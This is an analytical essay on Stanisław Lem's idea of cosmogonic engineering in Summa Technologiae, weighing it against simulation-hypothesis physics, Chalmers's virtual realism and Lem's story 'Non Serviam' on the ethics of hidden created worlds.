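# Stanisław Lem's cosmogonic engineering: the design of universes in Summa Technologiae

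## What did Lem mean by cosmogonic engineering?

Cosmogonic engineering is the hypothetical building of whole worlds, with laws that the builder chooses and conscious inhabitants who cannot discover that anyone built them. Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), a Polish writer known outside Poland mainly for the novel *Solaris*, introduced the term in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long philosophical treatise on what technology might eventually make possible. He modelled its title on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*.

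The Kraków publisher Wydawnictwo Literackie published the book in 1964, and Lem altered it for later editions. The University of Minnesota Press published the first complete English version in 2013, translated from the 1974 text by Joanna Zylinska, a media theorist at Goldsmiths, University of London. *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* (Leś, 2015), a study of the book's reception, quotes Lem's complaint that nobody in the West outside Germany had dared to translate it, and notes that some Western critics had relied on versions in other languages, such as Hungarian. An author who read only English could not have read the whole book before 2013, which matters for any claim about who borrowed from Lem.

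The framework of the *Summa* is cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Lem learned English by working through Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary, according to *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a monograph on Lem's essays (Majewski, 2018). The book's central idea is homeostasis, the maintenance of a stable state while conditions change. Shells, legs and body heat all help animals maintain it. According to Lem, every technology serves the same purpose, because tools extend the effort of living things to master their surroundings. On this view, civilisation has steadily widened the range of conditions under which homeostasis holds, and building a world to order would be the furthest extension of that process.

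Lem describes what is possible, not what will happen, and calls the book "a set of variously substantiated hypotheses". He points out that physicists can turn mercury into gold, as the alchemists dreamed of doing, but don't bother because the goal has lost its interest. He expects that an exact electronic copy of a human brain will likewise be possible but not worth making. He takes the same view of building worlds, and writes that if nobody ever builds one, "it will be out of choice rather than impotence".

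### From pantocreatics to the creation of worlds

Lem uses the word pantocreatics for everything that humans or other intelligent beings can achieve by gathering information and using it for a purpose. He divides the use of this information into two fields with no sharp boundary between them. Imitology reproduces what occurs in Nature and also makes things, such as cars, that natural law permits but that have never arisen on their own. Phantomology covers increasingly unlikely processes, and finally ones that contradict the laws of Nature.

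Lem admits that this last class should be empty, since nobody can do the impossible. He gets around this by proposing a different use for models. A physicist discards a model of an atom that does not match real atoms, but an engineer could keep it and use it as a building block for "some other matter". Natural law would still govern the machinery running the model, but the engineer would choose the rules by which the building blocks interact.

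Mathematicians already do this on paper. Lem compares them to a mad tailor who sews perfectly consistent garments without knowing whether any creature exists to wear them. Physicists occasionally find that one of these mathematical structures fits something in the world. Matrix calculus fit nothing known until Werner Heisenberg found a match for it in quantum mechanics. Lem suggests that future engineers might work in the other direction, choosing a structure that fits nothing in existence and building something that it fits.

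The book's seventh chapter, "The Creation of Worlds", works towards that possibility in four steps. It opens by comparing civilisation to a ship with huge engines and no rudder. Lem attributes the trouble to a surplus of knowledge. He estimated that the number of scientists was doubling every ten years and the number of discoveries only every thirty, so science would run out of people long before questions. He called this limit the information barrier.

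His first remedy, information farming, would breed theories much as evolution breeds organisms. The carriers of information that best represent their surroundings would survive. Linguistic engineering is modelled on the genetic code, which Lem calls a causal language because its "utterances" build things instead of describing them. He imagines an artificial successor that engineers could use without being able to understand it. The engineering of transcendence would give an artificial world a working afterlife. Lem judges that plan feasible but futile, because an afterlife that nobody can detect before dying would leave life before death unchanged.

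Lem drops the afterlife but keeps cosmogonic engineering, the building of "here-and-now" worlds. He writes that this "makes more sense to me and is definitely worth pursuing".

The name is a pun that is partly lost in English. Cosmogony is the study of how worlds arise. Zylinska explains in a note that the Polish *kosmogonika* has the same ending as *elektronika* (electronics), and so suggests a field in which people design things. The cosmogonic engineer, whom Lem also calls the Cosmogonist, creates worlds instead of studying their origin. Lem adds that he means "creation proper", not a replica of Nature.

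### The difference from phantomatics

Lem distinguishes cosmogonic engineering from the less ambitious phantomatics, his term for something close to virtual reality, which he described a chapter earlier. Suppose a man sits on a veranda with a rose in his hand while technicians record every impulse in his sensory nerves. Later they put him in a tepid bath in a dark room and play the recording back. He experiences the veranda again, with the garden and the smell of the rose, until he tries to get up. The recording cannot respond to him, so when he reaches for the staircase railing, he grabs air.

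Lem therefore does not count the playback as phantomatics. In phantomatics, signals run both ways, so the scene changes with what the person does, and the fiction has no exit into the real world.

Even then, the brain in the bath is a natural one that grew outside the machine and has a past there. The engineers have made a stream of signals, and the garden those signals depict does not exist. The Cosmogonist makes the garden and the man together, and the man has no second body lying in a bath. The man and the garden are both processes within one very large self-regulating system, and his pleasure in the rose is one of those processes acting on another.

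Nobody from the host world, which supplies the matter and energy, can join the inhabitant of a created world, just as nobody can enter another person's dream. Lem says a creature of flesh has no more access to a created world than a ray of sunlight has to the electrical processes of a computer modelling light. In one respect, though, the inhabitant is like the phantomatic machine's customer, since neither can tell from experience alone what is going on.

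Phantomatics and cosmogonic engineering also differ in aim. Phantomatics imitates the reality its customer already knows, and Lem introduces it as the "more modest task". The harder task is to make realities that obey different laws but seem just as real to the beings who live in them. Lem calls phantomatics a stepping-stone to this, which makes the remaining step sound smaller than it is, because the Cosmogonist has to produce minds, while a phantomatic machine uses one that already works.

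### The lesser project and the greater

Lem's Cosmogonist, unlike a god, builds inside Nature from the materials he finds there, so his work is subject to Nature's time limits. Stars burn out and most elements decay. If the Universe alternates between expansion and contraction, as Lem thought it might, then nothing anyone builds in it can outlast a phase of about twenty billion years. Lem considers a world designed to run for three or four billion years, about as long as evolution on Earth has taken, neither a very modest undertaking nor a particularly bold one.

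A bold plan would be to direct Nature instead of building within it, by taking charge of the evolution of the whole Universe. Lem calls the person who attempted this a "steersman of the Great Cosmogony". The image suits a cybernetic book, since, as Majewski notes, Wiener named cybernetics after the Greek word for helmsman. Lem lists some of the problems: where the energy would come from, what feedback the steersman would have to build into the process, and how he could make Nature control Nature through regulation alone, without overpowering it. Lem doesn't solve any of them. He says only, on whether the plan is absolutely impossible, "Maybe it is, but it is certainly also interesting", and then returns to the lesser worlds.

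The phrase "designing universes" could describe either project, so they are easy to confuse. Everything Lem goes on to say about inhabitants and what they could find out concerns the less ambitious project, an enclosed world that runs on the matter and energy of an existing cosmos and leaves that cosmos as it was.

### Why anyone would build a world

Lem says little about why a civilisation would create a world. Its reasons would emerge from its own development, he says, and he would rather not speculate. He does suggest that a created world might serve as a defence against the avalanche of information, an idea he lays the groundwork for much earlier in the book. There he treats the information barrier as a game between a civilisation and Nature. The civilisation wins if it learns to farm information and loses if it has to abandon whole fields of research for lack of people. It can also play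 for a draw through what he calls "encystment", sealing itself inside an artificial reality it has made and living on information of a different kind. Lem insists that encystment, unlike a perpetual-motion machine, breaks no law of Nature. An encysted civilisation would no longer be visible to observers elsewhere in space.

This motive fits the later proposal awkwardly. In the passage on encystment a civilisation encloses itself, but in the chapter on worlds beings with bodies cannot enter the new world. The people overwhelmed by information therefore remain so, and only a descendant civilisation, which they have programmed into the new world, benefits from the refuge.

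Lem's other reason for building a world is dissatisfaction with the existing one, and here too only the next generation benefits. He imagines a civilisation that finds our world not perfect enough and builds a second inside it. After several million years, the inhabitants of the second world also become discontented and build a third for their offspring from the materials they have. Lem's names for such worlds include "evil rectifiers" and "ontological repairers". The series ends when one of them is good enough, or at the latest when space runs out, since the hundred-thousandth civilisation cannot settle its children on the surface of an atom.

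At the start of the next chapter, Lem reviews technical history and places cosmogonic engineering, despite its scale, at the limit of only the first stage of technical evolution, beyond automated research, automated production and phantomatics. The book then turns to the second stage, in which technology enters the human body, which he describes as the last relic of Nature in a world that humans have otherwise remade. Majewski reads the *Summa* as a utopian project of autoevolution, the planned redesign of the human species, and the order of these two chapters supports this reading.

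### Lem's verdict, and Kołakowski's

Lem does not think that humans will one day make such plans. But he supposes that the galaxies contain countless intelligent worlds, and he argues that with so many, even the most improbable thing may happen, provided that it can be done at all. He finds it "rather improbable" that no one in all that "abyss of stardust" would arrive at the idea and attempt more than seems possible.

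The claim that someone would have the idea is true, since Lem had it himself. The claim that someone would try it depends on figures he does not supply. If each of *N* civilisations independently makes the attempt with probability *p*, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*Np*). With ten million civilisations and a probability of one in a million for each, that chance is about 1 in 22,000, so Lem is almost certainly right. With a probability of one in a trillion, it is above 99.99 per cent. A large number of civilisations therefore supports Lem's claim only if attempts are not too rare, and nobody knows how rare they are.

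In a 1964 review of the book in the journal *Twórczość*, titled "Informacja i utopia" ("Information and Utopia"), the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski called Lem an outstanding ideologue of technocracy. Leś considers the label deliberately belittling and shortsighted, since Lem had warned against handing government to machines. A note to the chapter on creating worlds supports Leś's view. In it, Lem writes that an information farm can reveal what is achievable, but that the decision whether to proceed must not be mechanised. Still, Kołakowski's charge partly fits the pages about cosmogonic engineering, where Lem discusses at length how to build a world but says very little about why anyone should. Lem later cut a chapter on art and technology that Kołakowski had attacked, but kept the one on creating worlds.

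Lem returned to the quarrel in a 1991 essay, "Thirty Years Later". According to Leś, he could not forgive Kołakowski for reprinting his scattered writings without revising his old opinion. Lem defended himself by pointing to inventions he had anticipated in the *Summa*, including the first virtual-reality goggles and gloves. This is a fair defence of the chapter on phantomatics, but not of cosmogonic engineering. Goggles feed signals to a brain that already exists, so their success is no evidence that an engineer could make a world together with the minds in it.

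## How would a designed universe be built, and could its inhabitants find out?

Lem's Cosmogonist starts with the laws, long before there are any inhabitants. He has to decide whether his world will be strictly deterministic or leave room for chance, and whether it will be finite or infinite. He also has to rule out certain events, because for Lem, saying that a world behaves regularly and that certain events cannot happen in it are "one and the same thing". The laws may change over time, but only within limits, because a world in which anything could follow anything would have no causes, and nobody could regulate it.

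Complete chaos would also be hard to make. The Cosmogonist takes his building material from Nature, which is orderly, so whatever he builds is likely to contain traces of that order. Lem cites the difficulty of compiling tables of random numbers. A digital machine produces a more random sequence than a person making one up, but not a perfectly random one. He is right about any machine that follows a fixed program, since anyone who has the program and its starting value can regenerate the whole sequence. A builder who wants true randomness has to take it from the host world, for example from radioactive decay.

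In Lem's view, time results from change, so the builder does not add it separately, and a world in which nothing happened would have no time. A created world could have several times running in different directions, some of them reversible, though an outside observer with his own clock would count only one. The builder can even take his plans from philosophy, such as Leibniz's pre-established harmony, in which things unfold in step without acting on one another, like two clocks that started together. A builder who scheduled every event in advance could let signals cross such a world at infinite speed.

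David Wolpert's *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), published in a journal as *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), divides a universe into a computer and everything around it. One universe simulates another if, for any starting state and any later moment, its computer can halt with a full description of the other universe at that moment. Wolpert proves that a universe able to run any program can simulate any universe whose behaviour a program can calculate, even if the two share no laws.

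This supports Lem's assumption that a builder can choose laws foreign to his own world, as long as they are computable. Wolpert's universes are deterministic and move in discrete steps, so the proof does not cover Lem's indeterministic worlds. It also requires a memory that can always grow and sets no limit on time or energy, whereas Lem's builder has limited amounts of all three.

The twenty-billion-year limit on time is looser than Lem thought. He believed that no star lasts longer than a dozen or so billion years, but the smallest stars burn for trillions. Most familiar elements also have isotopes that nobody has ever seen decay.

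### The machine and its energy

Lem gives one example of a finished world, which he warns is only meant to help the reader picture it. He imagines a system the size of ten Moons, a pyramid of feedback loops resembling a digital computer that repairs and organises itself. It probably draws its power from a star cluster. The impulses flooding through it are the starlight, weather, waterfalls and animals of the world inside. Some of these impulses together form a person with senses. Lem argues that this person experiences a waterfall as we do, because smells and shapes also reach us as electrical impulses in the brain.

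A star cluster would supply far more power than this machine could use. Ten Moons combined into one ball would measure about 7,500 kilometres across, slightly more than Mars, and all the power the machine took in would have to leave through its surface as heat. At room temperature, a ball of that size radiates roughly 8 × 10^16 watts, about half the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it took in the output of a single Sun, it would settle at nearly 80,000 degrees. Lem suggests turning the whole outer surface into an absorber of energy, but he doesn't mention a radiator. A larger and more thinly spread machine would solve the problem, and his argument doesn't depend on the machine being the size of ten Moons.

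To test the hypothesis that our universe is a computer simulation, the Bologna astrophysicist Franco Vazza has estimated how much energy it would take to simulate a world as detailed as ours. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from a limit on the information that a region of energy *E* and radius *R* can hold, 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* the speed of light. Erasing one bit dissipates at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature of the computer. Vazza generously sets *T* at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space.

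| What the computer simulates | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it (joules) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, down to the Planck length | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 | about 3 × 10^30 times the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth, down to the Planck length | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 | roughly the mass of a globular star cluster, turned into energy |
| The Earth, at lower resolution | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 | two minutes of the Sun's output |

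The Planck length is about 10^-35 metres. The lower resolution is about 10^-23 metres, because physicists have detected neutrinos energetic enough to expose anything coarser, and neutrinos pass through the planet.

The low-resolution Earth looks feasible to store but not to run. To keep track of those neutrinos, the program has to advance in steps of 4 × 10^-32 seconds. Vazza calculates that a black hole, in theory the fastest computer that physics allows, would need at least 4.2 × 10^13 seconds, or about 1.3 million years, to simulate one second on Earth (the paper mistakenly converts this to 14 million years). In the twenty billion years that Lem allowed, such a machine would simulate about four hours.

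Vazza's result undermines Lem's assumption that a builder working inside Nature would find enough energy and time there, at least if the builder wants a faithful copy of our world. But Lem didn't want a copy. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) distinguishes simulating *the* universe from simulating *a* universe, which could be either a part of ours or a universe with different laws. That difference matters for Lem's project because a faithful copy of even one planet would require the resources Vazza calculated, while a world with simpler laws might need far fewer.

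The amount of information a simulated universe needs depends on how detailed it is. Vazza calculates the most information a region can hold and assumes that a simulation needs that much. He concedes that about 10^17 bits are enough to describe how matter across the visible universe evolves on the largest scales. He doubts that an error-free simulation covering every scale could save much, but a Cosmogonist can design a world that has no smaller scales. Nobody knows how much detail a world needs to contain minds that do physics.

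In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on the paper, Edge and Brown (2026) object that Vazza shows only that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one. Vazza says much the same, and generates a million imaginary host universes with randomly chosen physical constants. In some of them, a computer with a modest power supply can simulate the low-resolution Earth in real time. This helps people who suspect that we are simulated, but not Lem's Cosmogonist, whose host universe is ours.

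### An exit that nobody suspects

A created world can be open or closed. The inhabitants of an open world could observe the Nature around it and would see that their world was subordinate to something larger, so Lem expects the Cosmogonist to build closed ones. Lem takes it for granted that the inhabitants can survive, and thinks the main difficulty is keeping them from learning that their world is artificial.

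The Cosmogonist has to make the existence of an exit "impossible to guess", because inhabitants who found a locked door would know that they were prisoners and would storm it, if only out of curiosity.

Lem's solution is infinity, and he describes two ways of applying it. In one, a force acting everywhere closes the world up like a sphere, so that people can travel all over it without reaching an edge. In the other, the force acts only near the boundary and shrinks everything that approaches. Suppose a traveller's first step covers one metre and each later step covers half as much as the one before. After *n* steps he has gone 2 − 2^(1−*n*) metres. Ten steps take him 1.998 metres, and he never reaches two metres, however many steps he takes. Each step also takes more energy than the last. Lem compares this to accelerating a body, which needs ever more energy as it approaches the speed of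 light and never reaches it.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré had described a similar world in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). Rulers there shrink along with the travellers, so every step measures the same and the inhabitants conclude that space is infinite. In Lem's version, travel takes increasing effort, which the travellers could measure. They might record this as a law of physics, as we did with the speed of light. But the speed of light is the same limit everywhere, while Lem's shrinking force acts only at the edge, so the inhabitants might ask why that place is different. The sphere is the safer design because it has no special place.

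### What a physicist inside could learn

Lem claims that the inhabitants cannot discover "in any way" that their world lies inside another, or establish whether anyone made it. Some of our philosophers, who had the same brains and senses as everyone else, have taught that the world has a creator. Lem says philosophers in the created world will teach this too. They will be right but unable to prove it, and the empiricists will shout them down as metaphysicians.

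A physicist then announces that everybody consists of electric impulses in constant motion. This is exactly how the Cosmogonist built them, but the announcement changes nobody's mind about whether matter is real. Later physicists find that the impulses consist of electrons and other particles. They learn no more about their origin from this than we learned about ours by finding particles inside the atom. They could learn that someone had created their world only by comparing it with the host world and seeing that theirs had one more level.

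However, Lem's physicist knows too much. An astronomer inside a simulation measures the temperature of a star as the program calculates it, and her data don't show the transistors doing the calculation. She would get the same readings if the program ran on clockwork. She could find electric impulses only if the builder had written them into her physics or if the hardware had affected it. Vazza makes a similar point with the video game *Pac-Man*. Conscious creatures in the game might notice that their world was grainy and even guess that it was simulated, but they would measure energy in Power Pellets and could not conceive of a third dimension. The claim that inhabitants cannot find out is therefore more plausible than the example Lem gives for it.

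The inhabitants of a created world also have less evidence than the customers of a phantomatic machine, because they have no body outside that world. Lem notes that the machine is the customer's only source of information about the outside world, but not about the state of his own body, which gives him something to check.

Inhabitants might still find evidence of a builder if their space is grainy. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2014), in *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation*, considered what a universe computed on a grid of points would look like from inside. A cubic grid is different along its edges than along its diagonals. The most energetic particles have the shortest wavelengths, so they should be the most sensitive to this difference. If we live on such a grid, the arrival directions of the highest-energy cosmic rays could show traces of it. The spectrum of these rays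 already implies that the spacing of any grid is no more than about 2 × 10^-27 metres.

A positive result would be remarkable, but it would be evidence of a grid and not necessarily of a builder, since physicists could conclude that space is naturally a lattice. Also, the test could detect a builder only if they had used a regular grid and had not disguised it.

Wolpert gives stronger support to Lem's side. If the laws are computable, the inhabitants cannot tell what is running them. Wolpert imagines builders who run their world under fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with data while it stays encrypted. Life inside would seem normal, but builders who lost the key would see what looked like random noise. Lem said that nobody from the host world could enter a created one. Without the key, Wolpert's builders could not look into theirs unless they did an enormous amount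 of computation.

Wolpert also proves that no general procedure can decide which universes could simulate a given one. So even inhabitants who knew all their own laws would have no mechanical way to work out which universes could be simulating theirs, though they might still settle particular cases.

All this assumes that the builders do not intervene. Wolpert's definition allows the beings who run the computer to overwrite the program as it runs, and the inhabitants might notice. Lem offers a reply a few pages earlier, where his imaginary designers refuse to add miracles to their world because scientists would make them part of physics.

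### The entropy clue

Lem then partly takes back his claim. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases in any system that receives no order from outside. Life on Earth has become more complex over billions of years only because the Sun's entropy has risen by far more. A created world that draws on a star would also import order, and careful inhabitants could notice that the entropy of their whole universe was not rising as it should. Lem calls this their "only chance". They might decide that the law of increasing entropy does not apply to very large systems, or they might work out that their "everything" receives energy from outside.

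This contradicts the claim that they cannot find out "in any way", because an outside source of energy would mean that something exists beyond their world. It would still not reveal a maker, since the Earth also gets its energy from outside and nobody infers from this that an engineer built it.

Lem may also have conceded more than he needed to. The heat in the machine's circuits has an entropy, and so do the simulated gases and stars, but the inhabitants measure only the simulated entropy. The machine needs power whether or not the world it computes runs down. A careful builder could therefore write laws under which entropy rises as expected, and the inhabitants would find nothing wrong. He would have to give the world enough order at the start to last, because it really would run down. Lem's clue works only if the inhabitants can measure the machine itself, as his physicist must do to discover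 electric impulses.

### Worlds inside worlds

Lem's series of worlds, each inside the last, has to end when space runs out. His machine is about 10^7 metres across and an atom about 10^-10, a difference of seventeen powers of ten. If each world were a tenth as wide as its parent, there would be room for about 17 levels. To reach the hundred-thousandth civilisation that Lem mentions, each world could be only about 0.04 per cent narrower than the one around it. The inhabitants of each world would then have to live in roughly a thousandth of their own space.

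Time also limits how many worlds can be nested. If each civilisation took five million years to grow discontented and build the next world, 100,000 of them would need 500 billion years. His limit of 20 billion years leaves time for only 4,000, unless clocks in the inner worlds run faster than those outside. Vazza's figures imply that in an inner world as detailed as ours, clocks would run enormously slower.

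A computed world is limited by computing power more than by space, because a simulated metre has no fixed size in the host. Wolpert proves that if one universe simulates a second and the second simulates a third, then the first also simulates the third. In Lem's series, the original machine therefore does the computing for every world inside it. A civilisation that builds a new world adds no computing power and uses part of what its own world already receives, so the supply to the outermost machine limits the whole series.

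Lem also assumes that every inner world must be smaller than the one containing it. Wolpert shows that if a universe is computable and can run any program, it can contain a computer that calculates the state of everything, itself included, at any chosen future moment. This seems to require an endless series of simulations within simulations, but the computer can finish. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, by which, roughly, a program can work with its own complete description.

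The computer can finish describing a moment only after that moment has passed. If it had finished by then, its memory would have to hold a description of its surroundings and a description of that same memory, which together would be longer than the memory itself. The computer also needs room to write the answer down. If its memory could always grow, a universe could contain a complete copy of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. Wolpert does not claim that our universe allows this. Lem's Cosmogonist has a fixed stock of matter and a deadline, so his series of nested universes has to stop.

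## Would the inhabitants be deceived, and would it be right to create them?

Someone who builds a world and hides this from the people living in it seems to be deceiving them. Lem raises this charge in the section on the engineering of transcendence, just before the section on cosmogonic engineering. He writes it as an argument between a group of critics, who speak as "we", and the Designers of an artificial world with a working afterlife.

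### The third part of the machine

The Designers want to cure a malaise that Lem says many Western intellectuals complain of. People who believe in nothing beyond this life have only comfort to live for, and comfort bores them. A beggar who expected eternal happiness had more to live for than they do. The Designers propose to make such expectations come true.

The designers would build a machine larger than a planet and program it only in outline, leaving landscapes, seas and intelligent organisms to evolve. One part would hold the organisms, another would hold their environment, and the third would be the Next World. When an inhabitant died, his personality would pass into the Next World through a special channel, and "selectors" would direct him to paradise, purgatory or hell. Other versions could reunite the dead with their relatives or merge them all into a single mind.

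The Designers cannot move into the world they create, but their children can be born there. Instead of conceiving a child in the usual way, parents would transfer the genetic traits recorded in their ovaries and testes into the machine, and future generations would have the afterlife their ancestors only dreamed of.

The critics object that this is deception, because a world made by the Designers isn't true. The Designers reply that if our own world had a creator, it would be a deception in the same sense. The critics say that the inhabitants would be trapped. The Designers answer that the new world might be as big as all the galaxies together, and ask whether the critics feel like prisoners of the stars. When the critics repeat that the world is not true, the Designers define truth as whatever can be verified. By that standard, their world contains more truth than ours, since even religious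 belief comes true there.

The Designers are right that having a maker does not make a world false. But the critics' charge of deception would be stronger if they based it on the maker's intent. To deceive people is to intend that they believe something false or fail to notice something true. Unlike nature, which has no intentions, Lem's Cosmogonist goes to great trouble to stop the inhabitants from guessing that there is an exit.

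The Designers' definition of truth, which counts only verifiable claims as true, also conflicts with Lem's later remark that philosophers in a created world who believe in a maker are right but cannot prove it. The Designers also promise too much, since their inhabitants expect to live forever and Lem concedes in the next section that no engineer can create eternity.

Lem rejects the plan for a different reason. Until they die, people in the new world live as we do. They can doubt the afterlife as easily as we can, and build the same bored consumer civilisation. All they gain is a "pleasant after-death disappointment". To change how they live, the Designers would have to give them evidence such as miracles, which would turn their faith into knowledge and make the next world a known continuation of this one. Lem concludes that the emptiness comes from the way society works, and that people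 need "a renaissance of society".

This is a strong objection to an afterlife meant to improve life before death, but it is much weaker from the point of view of someone who is dying. If a child dies and wakes up happy in the third part of the machine, the Designers have done her enormous good, whether or not she expected it. Lem leaves this benefit out of his verdict, even though the Designers plan to choose between worlds by the happiness each produces.

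### Virtual realism

The philosopher David Chalmers has since given a fuller answer to the complaint that an artificial world is not true. Lipski (2025) explains Chalmers's argument and applies it to Lem in *Metafizyka światów fantomatycznych Stanisława Lema* ("The Metaphysics of Stanisław Lem's Phantomatic Worlds").

Philosophers have usually treated a lifelong artificial experience as a sceptical hypothesis. This is a hypothesis that we cannot rule out and that, if true, would make most of our beliefs about the world false. Descartes imagined a demon who fed him false impressions, and Hilary Putnam imagined a brain in a vat connected to a computer. Chalmers argues, in an essay on the film *The Matrix*, that a lifelong computer simulation does not belong in this category. He describes it with three claims:

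- Beings outside physical space and time created it and everything in it.
- Physical processes consist, at bottom, of computation.
- Our minds are outside physical space but interact with it.

If we add that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, then anyone who accepts this description should also accept that we live in a matrix, and vice versa. But the description doesn't imply that you have no hands. Billions of people believe that someone created the world, and Descartes believed that the mind lies outside physical space. The claim about computation is unusual, but it is a theory of what hands are made of. Chalmers concludes that most everyday beliefs would be true even if we lived in a matrix.

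The argument depends on what words refer to. Suppose a lifelong inhabitant says he is reaching for a glass of water, while his biological body, which he has never seen, lies motionless in a pod. He learned the words "hand" and "water" from digital hands and digital water, so he is talking about those, and what he says is true. He is mistaken only about what they are made of, like anyone who has never heard of atoms.

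Someone who was unknowingly connected last night is worse off. His words still refer to things outside, so he has false beliefs about where he is now, though his beliefs about his past are true. Of the scenarios he considers, Chalmers accepts only one as fully sceptical, the one in which our experiences are random and seem orderly by an incredible coincidence.

In a later paper, *The Virtual and the Real* (2017), Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real because they have effects. A virtual stone, unlike a fictional one, can break a virtual mirror. A data structure in a computer does the breaking, so he identifies the virtual stone with that data structure. A critic could agree that the data structure is real and still deny that it is a stone. That objection is stronger for visitors, who know another kind of stone, than for people who have known only virtual stones.

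Lipski finds that Lem wavers on whether artificial worlds are illusory or real. In one story, the inventor Professor Corcoran keeps conscious electronic brains in boxes and says that their world is an illusion. In the *Summa*, Lem calls the phantomatic world fictional, but he begins the discussion by saying he isn't sure the experiences are only illusions and invites readers to judge. In the later story "Non Serviam", the narrator insists that what artificial beings perceive really exists inside the computer, independently of them. Lipski finds no difference between these beings and Corcoran's that would justify opposite verdicts.

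Lipski argues that Corcoran is wrong and that phantomatics deceives fewer people than Lem suggests. A person who has spent his whole life in the machine is in much the same position as the inhabitant of a matrix. A visitor who knows where he is meets real digital objects. A visitor who wrongly thinks he has left is mistaken about his present surroundings but not about his past. Lipski's example of a belief that really is false comes from Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a drug convinces people they wrote the *Divine Comedy*.

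Lipski does not apply this analysis to cosmogonic engineering, but extending it there strengthens the case for realism. The man in the phantomatic bath learned the word "rose" from roses outside the machine. An inhabitant of a created world has no body or past anywhere else, so his words can refer only to things in that world. Chalmers's claim about minds does not hold there, because the inhabitants' minds are processes in the same system as their surroundings. This makes them less like people in a matrix and more like us, if our minds are part of the physical world.

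In 1964, Lem writes that the people of his created world remain convinced that their existence is material and real, and he firmly adds, "rightly so". He says they are real because they consist of matter and energy, as we do, whereas Chalmers's argument would work whatever the host world was made of.

A Cosmogonist could still deceive his inhabitants about ordinary things. He could have started their world recently, with adults who remember childhoods they never had. If he lets the world develop over billions of years, as Lem imagines, their past is real too. Their important mistakes are then about whether anything exists outside their world and whether anyone made it. Virtual realism does not excuse the Cosmogonist for deliberately keeping them ignorant of these facts.

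### What a maker owes

If the inhabitants' waterfalls are real, then their pain is real too. Lem makes this point in "The Seventh Sally", a fable in which the inventor Trurl gives a deposed tyrant a miniature kingdom in a box to rule. Trurl considers the subjects a clever model, but his friend Klapaucius is horrified and argues that a perfect imitation of suffering is suffering. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett's anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) follows the fable directly with "Non Serviam" (1971), in which Lem considers the problem from the maker's point of view.

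"Non Serviam" (Latin for "I will not serve"), from Lem's collection *A Perfect Vacuum*, is a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb. Dobb works in personetics, the science of making conscious beings, or personoids, inside computers. Personoids have no bodies and live in a purely mathematical space, without light or darkness. Dobb's personoids live in eight dimensions. In the eight years he has watched them, they have passed through 300 generations and more than two thousand years of their own history.

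The reviewer sees nothing cruel in giving personoids a world inside a computer, since they could not live in ours. Some of Dobb's colleagues say the situation is symmetrical, because we could not live in theirs either. Dobb calls this sophistry, because humans clearly made the personoids and shut them in. The reviewer thinks the cruelty begins when the personoids ask whether someone created them.

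The way personoids are made is also troubling. According to the story's theory of consciousness, a perfectly logical machine would never be conscious, so the makers have to build in contradictions, including self-destructive tendencies and an inner conflict that is sometimes almost unbearable. The theory is fictional, but if it were true, nobody could make a humanlike mind that didn't suffer.

The personoids work out for themselves what they would owe a creator. One of them, EDAN 197, reinvents Pascal's wager, the argument that believers lose little if God does not exist and gain eternity if he does. A later personoid, ADAN 300, answers that an omnipotent God could have made his existence as obvious as that of any object, and that since he chose not to, he cannot justly punish anyone for doubting it.

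ADAN also denies that they owe a creator love, gratitude or reproach for creating them. Gratitude would make sense only if it were better to exist than not to exist, and nobody can do a favour or an injury to someone who doesn't exist. They serve only themselves, and their morality rests on an agreement to treat one another as they are treated.

If ADAN is right that Dobb did him no favour by creating him, then Dobb did him no wrong by it either. But this applies only to the act of creation. Dobb's computer has room for a hundred personoids, so he periodically destroys the surplus, and those he destroys already exist. An agreement based on reciprocity would not help them, because they have nothing to offer Dobb and no way to threaten him.

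Dobb finds ADAN's reasoning unanswerable. He can speed up the personoids' time, alter their senses or destroy them, but he does not think this power entitles him to anything. He admits he does not love them. He calls his eavesdropping infamous, yet continues it because he thinks science sometimes needs experiments that are hard to defend morally. He says he is doubly responsible, because he made the personoids and then bound them to his experiment.

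Dobb also imagines attaching an afterlife to the computer, where he would reward believers and torture the rest. He calls this the worst villainy an absolute master could commit against innocent beings. In 1964 Lem had dismissed almost the same device as futile.

The electricity bill arrives every quarter, and Dobb knows that his university superiors will one day make him switch off the machine for good. He will put this off as long as he can, which he regards as a simple duty and nothing to be proud of. He refuses to tell the personoids that he exists, because he would feel he was asking them for something. Because of his silence, they also cannot plead with him, or with anyone else, to leave the machine on.

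### Suffering and consent in the 1964 chapter

The critics in Lem's dialogue accuse the Designers of falsehood and imprisonment, but they don't ask who would suffer. The Designers suggest building worlds of various types to find out which has the greatest "sum of happiness". The people in the worlds that did badly would be unhappy because of an experiment.

Summing happiness also favours large populations. If ten billion people have nine units of happiness each, the total is 90 billion. If a hundred billion people have one unit each, it is 100 billion, so the Designers would have to prefer the second world even though everyone in it is much worse off. Letting the inhabitants evolve adds more suffering, since evolution on Earth involved hundreds of millions of years of predation and disease before there were people to benefit from it.

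Lem says nothing about consent either. The Designers could reply that no child agrees to be born. But parents live in the same world as their children, who can grow up to question them and ignore their wishes. The inhabitants of a created world can do neither if they cannot know that they have a maker. By hiding, the Cosmogonist makes it impossible for them to consent even afterwards. Revealing himself would create another problem, since they would then know that a stranger had complete power over them.

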